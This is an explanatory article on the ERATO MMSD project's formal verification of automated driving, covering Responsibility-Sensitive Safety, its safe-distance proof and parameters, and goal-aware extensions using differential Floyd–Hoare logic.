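# Formal verification of learning-enabled automated driving in Japan's ERATO MMSD project

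## The project, the driving software and the methods it started from

The Hasuo Metamathematics for Systems Design Project (ERATO MMSD) was a Japanese research project on how to show that computer-controlled machines, especially automated cars, behave safely. It ran from October 2016 to March 2025 under Ichiro Hasuo, a computer scientist at the National Institute of Informatics (NII) in Tokyo. The Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), a government funding body, funded it through ERATO, a programme for large basic-research projects that each have a single director. Many of the project's researchers worked in or near formal methods, a field of computer science that uses mathematical logic to state precisely what a program should do and to prove that it does so. They set out to extend these techniques from software to cyber-physical systems, which are physical machines controlled by software.

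### Organisation and partners

In *ERATO MMSDプロジェクト紹介*, his slides for the project's 2019 symposium, Hasuo wrote that an ERATO grant lasts five and a half years and provides at most 1.2 billion yen, then about 10.5 million US dollars. Two to four such projects start each year across all of science and engineering. He compared this with PEGASUS, a German programme in which government, industry and universities worked on performance criteria for automated driving. PEGASUS had 34.5 million euros for three and a half years, nearly four times the ERATO maximum, but it worked towards real products, while the ERATO money went mainly to new theory and algorithms.

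The grant was due to end in March 2022, but JST extended it under a scheme for projects whose host institution plans to continue the work permanently. The scheme allows at most three more years, and the project used all of them, ending in March 2025 according to the closing notice on the ERATO MMSD website. During the extension, a panel of five reviewers graded the project A+ in its second interim evaluation, JST's *ERATO蓮尾メタ数理システムデザインプロジェクト中間評価②概要書*. They counted 325 papers, 108 of them at conferences in the top two tiers of a computer-science ranking, and sixteen patent applications. The panel worked for the funder, and publication counts are evidence of academic standing rather than of safer cars. The reviewers wrote that whether society adopts the method depends on standardisation work still to come, and they hoped that a consortium of companies would form.

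Four research groups did the work:

| Group | Leader and base | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 0, Metatheoretical Integration | Shin-ya Katsumata, NII | General theories of how to extend a formal method |
| 1, Heterogeneous Formal Methods | Ichiro Hasuo, NII | Concrete extensions, together with control theory |
| 2, Formal Methods in Industry | Krzysztof Czarnecki, University of Waterloo, Canada | Application to an automated vehicle |
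| 3, Formal Methods and Intelligence | Fuyuki Ishikawa, NII | Testing, software engineering, machine learning |

The project also had smaller sites at Osaka University (control theory), Kyushu University (optimisation) and Kyoto University (program verification and mathematical foundations). In *Formal Methods for Cyber-Physical Systems, at Work*, Hasuo counted 28 researchers and more than 20 students in September 2019.

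Unlike the other groups, the Waterloo group had a car, the university's automated research vehicle Autonomoose, whose development Czarnecki led. In April 2018 the university signed a five-year joint research agreement with two Japanese organisations to develop methods for specifying and verifying embedded software and to demonstrate them on Autonomoose. University of Waterloo's *New research agreement advances engineering of safe automotive software* (2018) valued the agreement at $1.4 million, without specifying Canadian or US dollars. By the time of the second evaluation, JST described the partnership as reduced to exchanges of information and the like, because Waterloo had moved towards the safety of AI-based perception while Tokyo had moved towards mathematical proofs of driving rules.

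Mazda is the only carmaker documented as a partner of the project. Its engineers, including Kenji Kamijo and Yoshiyuki Shinya, wrote a paper with the project's Tokyo researchers, and other studies searched a Mazda path planner (the software that chooses the car's next trajectory) for avoidable collisions. The project had more industrial contacts that it did not name. In 2019 Hasuo reported work with five to ten companies, some of it under non-disclosure agreements, and NII Today's *Extending Formal Methods to Manufacturing* (2017) announced cooperation with unnamed "domestic automakers". The same issue mentions Toyota, but only as an outside example. Ishikawa recalled that NASA had used formal methods to look for a software cause behind the sudden-acceleration recall of 2009 and 2010, and had found none. The project also named Mitsubishi Heavy Industries in the news items collected under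 ERATO MMSD's *Best paper award at 21st International Colloquium on Theoretical Aspects of Computing*. That company's contribution concerned gas turbines.

### From software to cars

Hasuo came to manufacturing from category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes other mathematical theories in abstract terms. He told NII Today that software and cars start to look the same when described abstractly enough. But unlike a plain program, a car moves continuously, uses energy and has to react in real time. Other researchers had extended formal methods to cover such features, usually one technique and one feature at a time. Hasuo's group wanted a general method for making such extensions. In ERATO MMSD's notation, T is an existing technique for software and e is a new concern, such as continuous motion or probability. The project studied the step from T + e to an extended technique T(e)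 as a mathematical object. It called this work "metamathematics" because it is mathematics about mathematical theories.

In one early example, a program sets t to 0 and then keeps adding dt to it as long as t is at most 1. If dt is an infinitesimal, a number greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number, the program describes a quantity that grows smoothly from 0 to 1. No computer could run it, because the loop would repeat infinitely often. Hasuo and Kohei Suenaga, who later led one of the Kyoto sites, gave such programs an exact meaning with nonstandard analysis, a theory in which infinitesimals are actual numbers. They could then apply, unchanged, the rules of Floyd–Hoare logic, a standard method for proving statements about ordinary programs. In this example, t ends at 1 + dt, and the rules can be used to prove that t never exceeds 1.001. The driving proofs later used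 a different extension of Floyd–Hoare logic, which handles differential equations.

Automated driving was at first one application among several. In 2017 Hasuo promised at least five concrete improvements to manufacturing by 2022, such as cutting a day-long software test to half a day, and assigned driving to one of two application groups as a future challenge. The first interim evaluation, JST's *ERATO 蓮尾メタ数理システムデザインプロジェクト中間評価概要書*, partly explains why this changed. The original plan assumed white-box models, which describe a system's structure in full detail. Many physical products have no such model, so classical verification could handle them only to a limited extent. The project therefore took on a new theme, guarantees for systems with uncertainty, and put the safety of automated driving at the centre.

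Hybrid systems combine digital switching with continuous motion. Whether such a system can ever reach a bad state is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm answers the question correctly for every hybrid system. A fully automatic verifier for cars was therefore never available. Hasuo also cited large economic and social pressure for reliable automated driving.

### Inside an automated car

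An automated driving system divides roughly into three stages. Perception turns data from cameras, radar and other sensors into a description of the surroundings, including lanes and the positions and speeds of vehicles and pedestrians. Planning uses this description to choose a manoeuvre, such as a lane change, and then a trajectory, which is a path with a speed at each point. Control turns the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands and corrects for deviations many times a second. The research platform that Hasuo sketched with Waterloo had this structure, along with a test tool and a simulator that supplied the road shape, pedestrians and other cars.

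Learned components, which developers train on data, are mostly in perception. Programmers have never managed to write a dependable rule by hand for recognising a pedestrian in an image, but neural networks learn to do it from labelled examples. Planning can also involve learning, and some developers train a single network to go from sensor data to trajectory. Control is the stage closest to classical engineering. An error in one stage can affect all the later ones, so even a perfect planner will plan the wrong manoeuvre if it receives a wrong distance.

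How much such a system must handle depends partly on its level of automation, which ranges from 0 to 5. At Levels 1 and 2, the driver supervises constantly, and at Level 3 the driver may look away but must take over on request. At Level 4, as described in JST's *自動運転車の安全性の数学的証明に挑戦* (2024), the system does all the driving under set conditions, such as within a given area. At Level 5, it does all the driving without such conditions.

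The other notion is the operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of those conditions, including road types, speeds, weather, time of day and anything else the designers rely on. A Level 4 shuttle might have an ODD of one district, in daylight, below 40 kilometres per hour. ODDs matter for proofs because every theorem about driving has premises that must hold wherever the car drives. According to JST, one merit of the project's rules is that they make explicit the environments in which the subject vehicle, the automated car whose safety is in question, can be responsible for its own safety.

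### Proving, testing and monitoring

Formal verification tries to prove that a model of a system meets a specification, which is a requirement written in a formal language. If it fails, it may return a counterexample instead. Because the proof reasons about an arbitrary input, it covers infinitely many cases at once. For example, a proof in Floyd–Hoare logic can establish that a short program computes the factorial of N correctly for every N. The drawback is that someone has to write a model of the whole system, and the proof applies only to that model, which may differ from the real car.

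Testing runs the system, or a simulation of it, on finitely many inputs and checks each outcome, without requiring knowledge of how the system works internally. If no test fails, untested inputs could still cause failures, although statistics can sometimes bound how often failures occur. When a test does fail, an engineer can start working on the bug right away, whereas the benefit of a proof is clear only to someone who understands all its assumptions. Partly for this reason, the project invested heavily in better testing, including falsification, an automated search for an input that makes the system violate its specification.

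Monitoring is a still more modest method, which checks one recorded or ongoing run and reports where it meets or breaks a specification. In an example from Hasuo, a monitor searches the log of a drive for "Frequent gear changes within 3 sec after shifting up to 4th" and returns the stretch from 18.9 to 23.2 seconds. This is hard because time is continuous. A matching stretch could begin at second 1, 1.01 or 1.001, so there are infinitely many candidates, and the algorithm has to treat whole ranges of them together. The project's tool for fixed time limits handled about a million events per second on a laptop. Companies often find it hard to commit to a number, so another tool left the limit open and returned every value that fits. It handled about ten thousand events per second.

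Hasuo described the overall aim as "down-scalable" methods, where half the effort still gives about half the assurance. He argued that carmakers need such methods. Classical verification gives no assurance until the full model exists, while testing and monitoring are closer to down-scalable.

Neural networks are hard to verify for two reasons, even though their developers can read every weight. The first is the difficulty of writing a specification. Proving that a network detects pedestrians requires a formula over pixel values that is true exactly when a pedestrian is in the picture, and with such a formula there would be little need for the network. Researchers can prove narrower properties, such as that small changes in brightness leave the output unchanged, but these don't show that the network detects pedestrians.

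The second difficulty is the size of the networks. In a common design, each unit is either active or inactive for a given input, so a network with n such units has up to 2 to the power n patterns of activity, and a naive proof has to consider them all. With 300 units, that is already more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and perception networks are far larger. Better algorithms can rule out most of the patterns for small networks. For large ones, the project mostly treated the learned part as a black box and tried to keep the whole car safe whatever that part does. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a method of writing driving rules that provably prevent collisions when followed, suits this approach because it constrains what the car does, regardless of how the software produces that behaviour.

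### Signal temporal logic

All three activities need requirements that a computer can check, and for driving these concern quantities that change over time. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for them. Its simplest formulas compare a measured quantity with a number, such as d < 20, where d is the distance in metres to the vehicle ahead. "And", "or", "not" and "implies" combine formulas, and temporal operators add time. "Always", written □, requires a formula to hold at every moment of an interval, while "eventually", written ◇, requires it to hold at one moment at least. A time bound on the operator fixes the interval, counted in seconds from the moment of evaluation. (A further operator, "until", requires one formula to hold up to the moment when another becomes true.)

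Put together, a driving requirement might look like this:

$$\Box_{\le 60}\,\bigl(d < 20 \;\rightarrow\; \Diamond_{\le 3}\; d \ge 20\bigr)$$

The formula requires that, at every moment of the next 60 seconds, if the distance to the vehicle ahead is below 20 metres, it is at least 20 metres at some moment within the following 3 seconds. The numbers are only illustrative. A car whose gap falls to 18 metres and recovers after two seconds passes, and one that stays closer than 20 metres for five seconds fails. A car that repeatedly dips to 19 metres for a little over three seconds also fails, though a human judge might accept it. A gap of half a metre that lasts two seconds passes. Writing a formula that matches what people mean by safe driving is a large part of the work, and NII (2024) announced one result of it, a mathematical formulation of the hazardous scenarios in ISO 34502, an international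 standard for the safety of automated driving.

### The safety case

Developers, and then regulators, have to decide whether a vehicle may go on the road. A safety case is a document that supports this decision with a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. It breaks a top claim into smaller claims until each one rests on something a reviewer can inspect. JST's project page, *HASUO Metamathematics for Systems Design*, similarly describes the project's use of logic as a "top-down" method that splits a safety goal into assumptions that are easier to check and enforce.

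JST's *Accelerating social acceptance of self-driving technology* contrasts logical proof with the two mainstream kinds of evidence, accident statistics and simulation tests. Both leave open why the result should count as safe enough and how to explain it to the public. JST thinks a proof could be the ultimate form of guarantee, but that is too strong if it refers to the whole car. The theorem establishes that accidents do not occur as long as the car follows the rules, which is one claim among several in a safety case.

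Suppose the top claim is that the subject vehicle causes no collision on a certain motorway in dry daylight. A proof can settle the supporting claim that a car which keeps a specified distance can always stop in time. A monitor in the car could supply evidence on every trip for a second claim, that the planner keeps that distance. Track tests can back a third, that the brakes deliver the deceleration assumed in the proof. For the claim that perception measures the distance correctly, the evidence is mostly statistical and comes from whatever vehicles, lighting and road surfaces the test data included.

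## The safe-distance rule and its proof

The best-known result of RSS is the safe distance, which establishes the safety-case claim that a car can always stop in time. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua introduced RSS at Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance technology, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), as an alternative to demonstrating safety by mileage. Human drivers in the United States have roughly one fatal accident per million hours, and the paper set a target rate a thousand times lower. Demonstrating that rate statistically would take about 30 billion miles of test driving at 30 miles per hour, and the testing would have to start again after any change to the planning software.

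### A condition and a response

Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, restated the method in terms of program logic. An RSS rule consists of a condition and a proper response. The condition is a formula about present values, such as positions and speeds, so a computer can check it immediately. The proper response is a way of driving that usually ends with the car stopped. The rule is valid if no collision can follow when the car starts the response while the condition holds. Checking the condition therefore establishes that the response will avoid a collision, much as checking a precondition in Floyd–Hoare logic establishes that a program will behave correctly before it runs. Each rule covers one driving scenario, such as two cars in a single lane.

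No such rule could exist if other drivers might do anything at all. A car in the middle lane of a motorway, with vehicles on every side, has no escape if they all close in. Forbidding that position would amount to "staying in the parking lot", as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put it. They turned instead to the duty of care, the legal idea that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Human drivers already rely on it when they assume that the car alongside won't swerve into them. RSS spells it out in five principles:

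1. Do not run into the car ahead.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not insist on the right of way when someone else fails to give it.
4. Take care where visibility is poor.
5. Prevent a crash whenever you can do so without causing another.

In a proof, the principles become limits on what other vehicles may do. The subject vehicle must also obey these limits so that others can rely on it. For example, merging from behind a building would never be safe if a hidden car could be approaching at any speed. RSS therefore lets the merging driver assume a maximum speed for hidden traffic at that spot, and requires an approach slow enough to be safe against any car within that limit.

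The five principles are informal, so someone has to translate them into mathematics for each scenario. They also set no limit on how hard the car ahead may brake, although the safe-distance rule depends on one. Hasuo gives the example of a comet that hits the front car and stops it instantly. The designers exclude this case on the grounds that nobody would blame the car behind.

### The formula

In the simplest scenario, the subject vehicle follows another car in one lane and neither drives backwards. The condition is

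$$x_f - x_r > \max\left(0,\; v_r\rho + \frac{a_{\max}\rho^2}{2} + \frac{u^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right)$$

where u = v_r + a_max·ρ is the highest speed the subject vehicle can reach before it starts to brake.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| x_f − x_r | Gap between the rear of the front car and the front of the subject vehicle | |
| v_r, v_f | Speeds of the subject vehicle (rear) and the front car | 25 m/s each |
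| ρ | Longest time the subject vehicle needs before it starts to brake | 0.5 s |
| a_max | Strongest acceleration of the subject vehicle during that time | 2 m/s² |
| b_min | Braking rate that the subject vehicle then reaches at least | 4 m/s² |
| b_max | Hardest braking assumed of the front car | 8 m/s² |

The proper response is to brake at a rate of at least b_min after a delay of at most ρ. During the delay, the subject vehicle may do anything except accelerate faster than a_max. Hasuo describes b_min as the strongest comfortable braking and b_max as emergency braking, and the rule requires b_min to be less than b_max.

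### The proof

The rule does not fully specify how the cars behave, so the proof begins with the worst case. The subject vehicle accelerates at a_max throughout the response time ρ, while the front car immediately brakes at b_max until it stops. If the cars do not collide in this case, they do not collide in any milder one.

The gap is smallest either at the very start or when the subject vehicle comes to rest. While both cars move, the subject vehicle's speed minus the front car's only grows, because the subject vehicle speeds up during the delay as the front car slows down, and afterwards both brake but the front car brakes harder. Once the front car has stopped, this difference equals the subject vehicle's speed, which can't be negative. The difference can therefore pass from negative to positive but never back. The gap widens while the difference is negative and narrows while it is positive,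 so once the gap starts to narrow, it never widens again.

This step of the proof requires b_min to be smaller than b_max. If the subject vehicle braked harder than the front car, the gap could narrow and then widen again, and a check at the two ends could miss a collision in between.

The remaining step is to check the gap at the start and at the end. The initial gap must be positive, which accounts for the 0 in the formula. During the delay, the subject vehicle covers v_r·ρ + ½·a_max·ρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + a_max·ρ. Stopping from a speed v at a braking rate b takes a distance of v²/(2b), which gives the third term. The front car covers v_f²/(2·b_max) before it stops. The final gap equals the initial gap plus the front car's distance minus the subject vehicle's. Requiring it to be positive and rearranging gives the condition. If the front car is still moving when the subject vehicle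 stops, the gap has been widening all along, so the check at the start is enough.

Hasuo calls the choice of worst case obvious, and for this rule it is. But he warns that mistakes are easy to make by hand in more complex scenarios, and recommends theorem provers such as KeYmaera X, in which a computer checks every step. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used KeYmaera X to model the cars' free choices and continuous motion, and proved that the rule prevents collisions and is optimal in the direction of travel. Hasuo's group in the ERATO project instead built its own logic for such proofs, differential Floyd–Hoare logic (dFHL). *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes it, along with rules that also guarantee reaching a goal.

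The theorem covers a single braking manoeuvre, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extended it to a whole drive by induction. No collision occurs while the distance is safe. As soon as it stops being safe, the car begins its response, and the theorem rules out a collision until the distance is safe again or the car has stopped. A stopped car may not set off until the distance is safe, and the argument then repeats.

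When several cars are nearby, the subject vehicle computes its response to each one separately and applies the strictest limit on its acceleration. This works only because the definitions never impose conflicting requirements. If RSS also required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, a driver between a braking car and a fast follower would have to brake and accelerate at once.

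Mobileye's 2017 paper covers more than rear-end collisions between cars travelling in the same direction, although NII Today (2023) described its rules as limited to them. It also defines a sideways safe distance, and counts a situation as dangerous only when both the sideways and the lengthwise distances are too short. Cars that are side by side must then stop drifting towards each other, and cars in line must brake. For oncoming cars, the two stopping distances are added, whereas for cars travelling in the same direction one is subtracted from the other. If both oncoming cars travel at 25 m/s and brake at 4 m/s², with the other values as in the table, they need 194.5 metres between them. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) still builds on these distances.

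### A worked example

Both cars drive at 25 m/s, or 90 km/h. During the half-second delay, the subject vehicle covers 12.5 + 0.25 metres and reaches 26 m/s. Braking from that speed takes 26²/8 = 84.5 metres, while the front car stops within 25²/16, or about 39.1 metres. The safe distance is therefore 12.5 + 0.25 + 84.5 − 39.1, or about 58.2 metres. At 25 m/s, this is a gap of 2.3 seconds, slightly more than the two seconds that human drivers learn to leave.

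If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops within 31.25 metres, and the safe distance rises to 66 metres. A subject vehicle that kept 58.2 metres and responded exactly as the rule allows would hit the stationary car at about 7.9 m/s, or 28 km/h. The theorem remains true because it covers only front cars that brake at 8 m/s² or less. The subject vehicle could probably have avoided the collision by braking at about 4.4 m/s² instead of 4, but the proof does not guarantee that it would.

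### What the rules are for

One use is to assign liability. Under RSS, a road user who fails to make the proper response is responsible for the accident. When nothing blocks the view, two cars that both comply cannot collide, so if they do collide, at least one must have broken the rules. Hasuo sees this as an answer to manufacturers' uncertainty about where their responsibility ends, which holds back deployment. NII Today also listed insurance and legislation as possible uses.

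Still, RSS is one interpretation of the duty of care, and a court need not adopt it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also found a case that their definition does not resolve. A car is following another at a safe distance when the leading car swerves at the last moment, and the follower hits a stationary vehicle that the leading car had been hiding. The follower was entitled to assume that the leading car was keeping its distance from whatever lay ahead. The leading car broke the rules but wasn't in the collision.

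*Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) raises a different objection, that RSS can assign responsibility wrongly when a driver helps other road users by departing from the proper response. The fifth principle partly answers this by requiring evasive manoeuvres, but the 2017 paper accepts only those that begin within the limits of the proper response. A helpful move outside those limits would still count against the driver.

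RSS also gives a measure of risk, the margin by which a car satisfies the condition. In the worked example, a gap of 50 metres scores about −8.2. The more common measure is time to collision, the time until two vehicles would meet if both kept their course and speed. For two cars at the same speed, time to collision is infinite even if they are five metres apart, whereas the RSS score is about −53. The RSS score is easy to compute from recorded drives, but it depends on every assumption in the formula.

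Hasuo proved a general theorem about compliance for use in a safety case. Under the theorem, a drive contains no collision if, at every moment, either the condition of some proved rule holds or the car is carrying out a proper response that it began while the corresponding condition held. The theorem is difficult to apply directly for two reasons. Automated driving software mixes numerical optimisation with learned components, so proving that it always complies is very hard. The rules must also cover every scenario the car meets, and Hasuo estimated that there are probably hundreds for a fixed route or an expressway. He addresses both problems by having a simple controller take over when a condition is about to fail, which gives assurance at least in the scenarios that have a rule.

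Hasuo calls proved rules "common assets of humankind" because a proof always remains valid, though each rule is useful only in an operational design domain (ODD) where its bounds hold.

### Who sets the numbers

The theorem does not specify which values to use. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledged a trade-off in choosing them. A very large b_max makes the assumption almost certain to hold, but in the limit it treats every car ahead as if it were already standing still. In the worked example, that would mean a gap of 97 metres, and normal traffic could not flow. They argued that regulators should choose reasonable values, with separate ones for robotic cars, wet roads and ice.

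Published parameter values vary widely. Hasuo cites values from a calibration study on naturalistic driving data that differ from the worked example only in response time, which is 0.3 seconds instead of 0.5. This cuts the safe distance to 50.4 metres. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, includes several models of how a careful driver would react. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists the numbers for one of them: a reaction time of 0.75 seconds, comfortable braking of 4 m/s², and maximum braking of 6 m/s² for the subject vehicle and 7 m/s² for the other vehicle. These models are separate from RSS, but their numbers can be used in its formula. With a_max at 2 m/s², the safe distance at 25 m/s is 62.5 metres if the subject vehicle brakes comfortably and 33.2 metres if it brakes at its maximum. *Scenario-based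 assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) describes another model based on the same regulation, with a reaction time of only 0.35 seconds.

Values calibrated to average human driving may be too lax in bad conditions and too strict in good ones, according to the studies that *VLM-CASE* (2026) reviews. Road friction and braking ability change from day to day, so any fixed value will be unsafe on some occasions and needlessly cautious on others.

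The usual response is to adapt the values while the car is driving. *SafeCast* (2025), a system that forecasts other vehicles' movements, infers their acceleration and braking limits from their recent trajectories. *VLM-CASE* proposes fitting the safety margins to the surroundings with a vision-language model, a neural network that processes images together with text.

Inferring the braking limit b_max from a driver's past behaviour or estimating it with a neural network should make driving less stiff, but either method weakens the guarantee that the proof gives. A driver who has braked gently for the last ten seconds can still brake hard in the eleventh, so a limit inferred from past behaviour is only a forecast. If a neural network supplies b_max, the theorem holds only when the network is right, so the proof again depends on a learned component, which RSS was supposed to prevent. A defensible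 compromise would be to let such estimates lengthen the distance freely, for example on ice, but never shorten it below a fixed minimum.

### IEEE 2846

Standardisation has so far settled which assumptions to consider. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) issued IEEE 2846 in April 2022. According to IEEE's *Overview of P2846 20220117* (2022), its binding part is a minimum set of assumptions about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users in an initial set of scenarios. An earlier status report, IEEE (2021), listed the properties these assumptions cover, including speed, heading, braking capability and response time. The working group reviewed RSS alongside other formal models, and the standard is meant to be technology-neutral.

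Two carmakers could therefore both follow IEEE 2846 and choose different values for b_max. According to the working group's web page, IEEE's *WG: VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety*, the standard also does not cover errors of perception and prediction or guarantee overall safety. In April 2025, IEEE (2025) published IEEE 3321, a recommended practice to help developers find suitable values or ranges. An amendment to the main standard, 2846a, adds scenarios and road users. IEEE (2026) reported in May 2026 that the approved draft was on sale and that the formal edition would follow in the summer.

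Mobileye reports that an industry alliance in China approved a standard that uses RSS as the basis for defining minimum distance, dangerous situations and proper responses. Mobileye has an obvious interest in promoting RSS, and a standards body's adoption of RSS is not evidence about its effect on accidents.

### Over-caution, rule-breakers and people on foot

Critics also complain that cars under RSS drive too cautiously. The worst cases in the proof rarely happen together, and a car that always allows for them leaves long gaps, into which other drivers will merge. Some of this caution can be removed without any loss of rigour. In the worked example, assuming that the subject vehicle might accelerate during its delay adds about 6.6 metres to the safe distance. *eRSS-RAMP* (2024) describes a variant called RSS_X, which replaces the maximum acceleration with the car's most recent one and adds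 a standstill gap. This is sound if the software keeps the car's acceleration at or below that value during the delay.

Another way is to allow more kinds of response. A subject vehicle that may swerve as well as brake needs less distance, and Hasuo points to work on this by Czarnecki's colleagues at Waterloo. He also mentions an extension called RSS+, which adjusts the balance between safety and other goals in advance, as a step towards more practical rules, but *eRSS-RAMP* criticises it as potentially over-conservative.

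RSS cannot guarantee safety against drivers who ignore the rules, and its proponents don't claim that it does. The fifth principle adds a second layer of protection by requiring the subject vehicle to look for an evasive manoeuvre if the other car fails to respond properly. The vehicle plans this manoeuvre on the assumption that the other car will keep accelerating or braking at its current rate, and will stay stopped if it brakes to a halt. Reckless drivers are the least likely to behave so predictably, so the principle requires an attempt to avoid a collision but doesn't guarantee success. A safety case for roads shared with human drivers would need traffic data on how often they break RSS's assumptions.

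Pedestrians are harder to fit into the scheme because they have no lane and can change direction almost at once. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assign them possible routes and a priority that depends on the place. A pedestrian standing in a residential street could set off in any direction. Assuming a delay of half a second and 2 m/s² for both speeding up and stopping, the pedestrian covers 50 centimetres, so the car must be able to stop outside a circle of that radius. At a crossing where the pedestrian has a red light, the car may assume that the pedestrian will wait. If the pedestrian steps out anyway, the car must stop if it still has room. If it does not, RSS does not hold the car responsible, which may be a fair way to assign blame but does not protect a child who runs into the road after a ball.

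Developers can adjust the parameters, and a town could require stricter ones near a school. Adjusting them isn't enough for cyclists, who ride in the lane, beside it and sometimes against the traffic. The 2017 rules contain no worked example for cyclists, so a developer has to decide how suddenly a cyclist may swerve before proving anything.

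## Proving that a car can reach a safe stop

The safe-distance rule keeps the subject vehicle from hitting the car ahead, but it doesn't control where the subject vehicle ends up. If a Level 3 car asks its driver to take over and the driver doesn't respond, the car should cross to the shoulder and stop. A car that merely avoids collisions may never get there. NII Today's *Mathematically Verifying the Safety of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) describes pulling over as one of the most important scenarios for automated driving systems, and also mentions a car that has to stop at a roadside emergency phone.

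Hasuo's group extended RSS to cover such goals and called the result goal-aware RSS (GA-RSS). Under a GA-RSS rule, a subject vehicle that starts the proper response while the condition holds must both avoid collisions and reach a stated goal. The group published the method with engineers from Mazda in July 2022.

### How a careful car misses its stop

The group's main example has two driving lanes and a shoulder, numbered Lanes 1 to 3. The subject vehicle is in Lane 1 with another car ahead of it, and two more cars are in Lane 2. The subject vehicle has to cross Lane 2 and stop at a given point on the shoulder.

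Suppose that all four cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), that the rear car in Lane 2 is exactly alongside the subject vehicle, and that the other values are the same as in the earlier worked example (a response time of 0.5 seconds, and 2, 4 and 8 m/s² for a_max, b_min and b_max). The safe distance at this speed is 40.4 metres. Since RSS forbids reckless cutting in, the subject vehicle may change lanes only when it is at least 40.4 metres ahead of the rear car or behind it. Both cars hold the same speed, so the distance between them never changes. The road ahead in Lane 1 is clear enough that the safe-distance rule never requires the subject vehicle to brake, so it drives past its stop while obeying every rule.

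National Institute of Informatics' *A New Method for Mathematically Proving the Safety of Automated Driving Vehicles* (2022) describes the same failure as short-sighted collision avoidance. A human driver would plan further ahead and either speed up to merge in front of the neighbouring car or brake to merge behind it. Speeding up makes room behind, but it leaves less road before the stop, brings the subject vehicle closer to the car ahead in Lane 1, and raises the speed from which it must brake. A rule for this scenario has to resolve these conflicts before the manoeuvre starts.

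### Four parts instead of three

A triple {A} α {B} in Floyd–Hoare logic consists of a program α, a precondition A that describes the state before the program runs, and a postcondition B that describes the state afterwards. This is enough for a program that computes a factorial, because the intermediate values of its variables don't matter. A car must also be safe along the way, but a program that drives through another vehicle and then stops on the shoulder would still satisfy a triple whose postcondition is "stopped on the shoulder".

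The group's differential Floyd–Hoare logic (dFHL) therefore uses quadruples:

$$\{A\}\;\alpha\;\{B\} : S$$

The fourth part, S, is the safety condition. The quadruple is valid if the program α, started in any state where A holds, finishes in a state where B holds, and S holds throughout. B expresses the goal. An RSS rule fits this form directly, as *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) explains, with A as the condition, α as the proper response and S as the absence of a collision.

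dFHL requires the program to end. Many versions of Floyd–Hoare logic establish only that B holds if the program ends, so a program that runs forever satisfies any postcondition. Under those versions, a car that cruised endlessly in Lane 1 would count as having reached the shoulder.

The programs themselves contain the usual assignments, if-statements and loops, plus one construct for physical motion, the differential while. It consists of a condition and a set of differential equations, which specify how fast each quantity changes. The car follows the equations for as long as the condition holds, and the program moves on at the first moment when it fails. Braking to a standstill looks like this, where y is the position, v the speed, a the acceleration, and a dot means "rate of change of":

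$$a := -b_{\min};\quad \mathsf{dwhile}\,(v > 0)\,\{\dot{y} = v,\ \dot{v} = a\}$$

The condition must use a strict inequality such as v > 0, or a combination of such inequalities, so that there is always a first moment at which it fails.

### Invariants, variants and a car that never stops

To prove something about an ordinary loop, a programmer looks for an invariant, a statement that stays true through every pass. To prove that the loop ends, the programmer also looks for a variant, a quantity that cannot go below zero and falls by at least one in each pass.

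dFHL's rule for the differential while uses rates of change, because continuous motion has no separate passes as an ordinary loop does. An expression that starts at zero and has a zero rate of change stays at zero, and one that starts positive and never decreases stays positive. Either property can serve as an invariant. The variant is an expression that falls until it reaches zero, when the motion ends.

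A falling variant is not enough, because it might approach zero without reaching it. For example, a car whose braking force weakens in proportion to its speed would keep slowing down but never stop. The rule therefore requires a third expression, the terminator, which limits how slowly the variant may fall. The terminator must be negative at the start and must never increase, and the variant's rate of change must always be at or below it. The car above fails this test because its deceleration shrinks towards zero.

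The last step of the pull-over shows the rule at work. The subject vehicle is already on the shoulder, and its proper response is to cruise until it has to brake, and then to brake at b_min. Call the distance left to the stopping point r. The response can succeed only if the braking distance fits into it:

$$\frac{v^2}{2\,b_{\min}} \le r$$

At v = 20 m/s and b_min = 4 m/s², the left-hand side is 400/8, or 50 metres. If 130 metres remain, the subject vehicle has a margin of 80 metres.

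While the subject vehicle cruises, the margin is the variant. It falls by 20 metres every second, and the terminator is −v, which is negative and constant. By the proof rule, cruising therefore ends, in this case after four seconds with exactly 50 metres left. The vehicle then brakes, and the speed becomes the variant, with −b_min as its terminator. The invariant is that the margin equals zero. It holds because the distance left and the braking distance v²/(2·b_min) both shrink at the rate v when the speed falls by b_min each second. After five seconds the speed is zero. Since the margin is still zero, the distance left is zero too, so the vehicle stops exactly at the required point.

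The safe-distance rule has a proof of the same kind. Its invariant is that the gap stays larger than the safe distance, which is recalculated at each moment from the current speeds and the remaining response time. In the earlier example at 25 m/s, the safe distance was 58.2 metres. If the subject vehicle starts with a gap of 60 metres and the worst case occurs, the gap and the safe distance shrink by the same amount, and the two cars stop 1.8 metres apart. The 2017 proof did not use this invariant. Finding a suitable invariant is usually the hard part of such a proof, and checking it is mostly differentiation.

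The group also proved that dFHL is sound, which means that its rules can derive only valid quadruples.

### The relation to Platzer's logic

dFHL is a variant of differential dynamic logic (dL), which the computer scientist André Platzer developed for systems that mix programs with continuous motion. KeYmaera X, the theorem prover behind the machine-checked proof of the safe-distance rule, works in dL. A typical statement in dL has the form A ⇒ [α]B, meaning that if A holds now, B will hold after every run of α.

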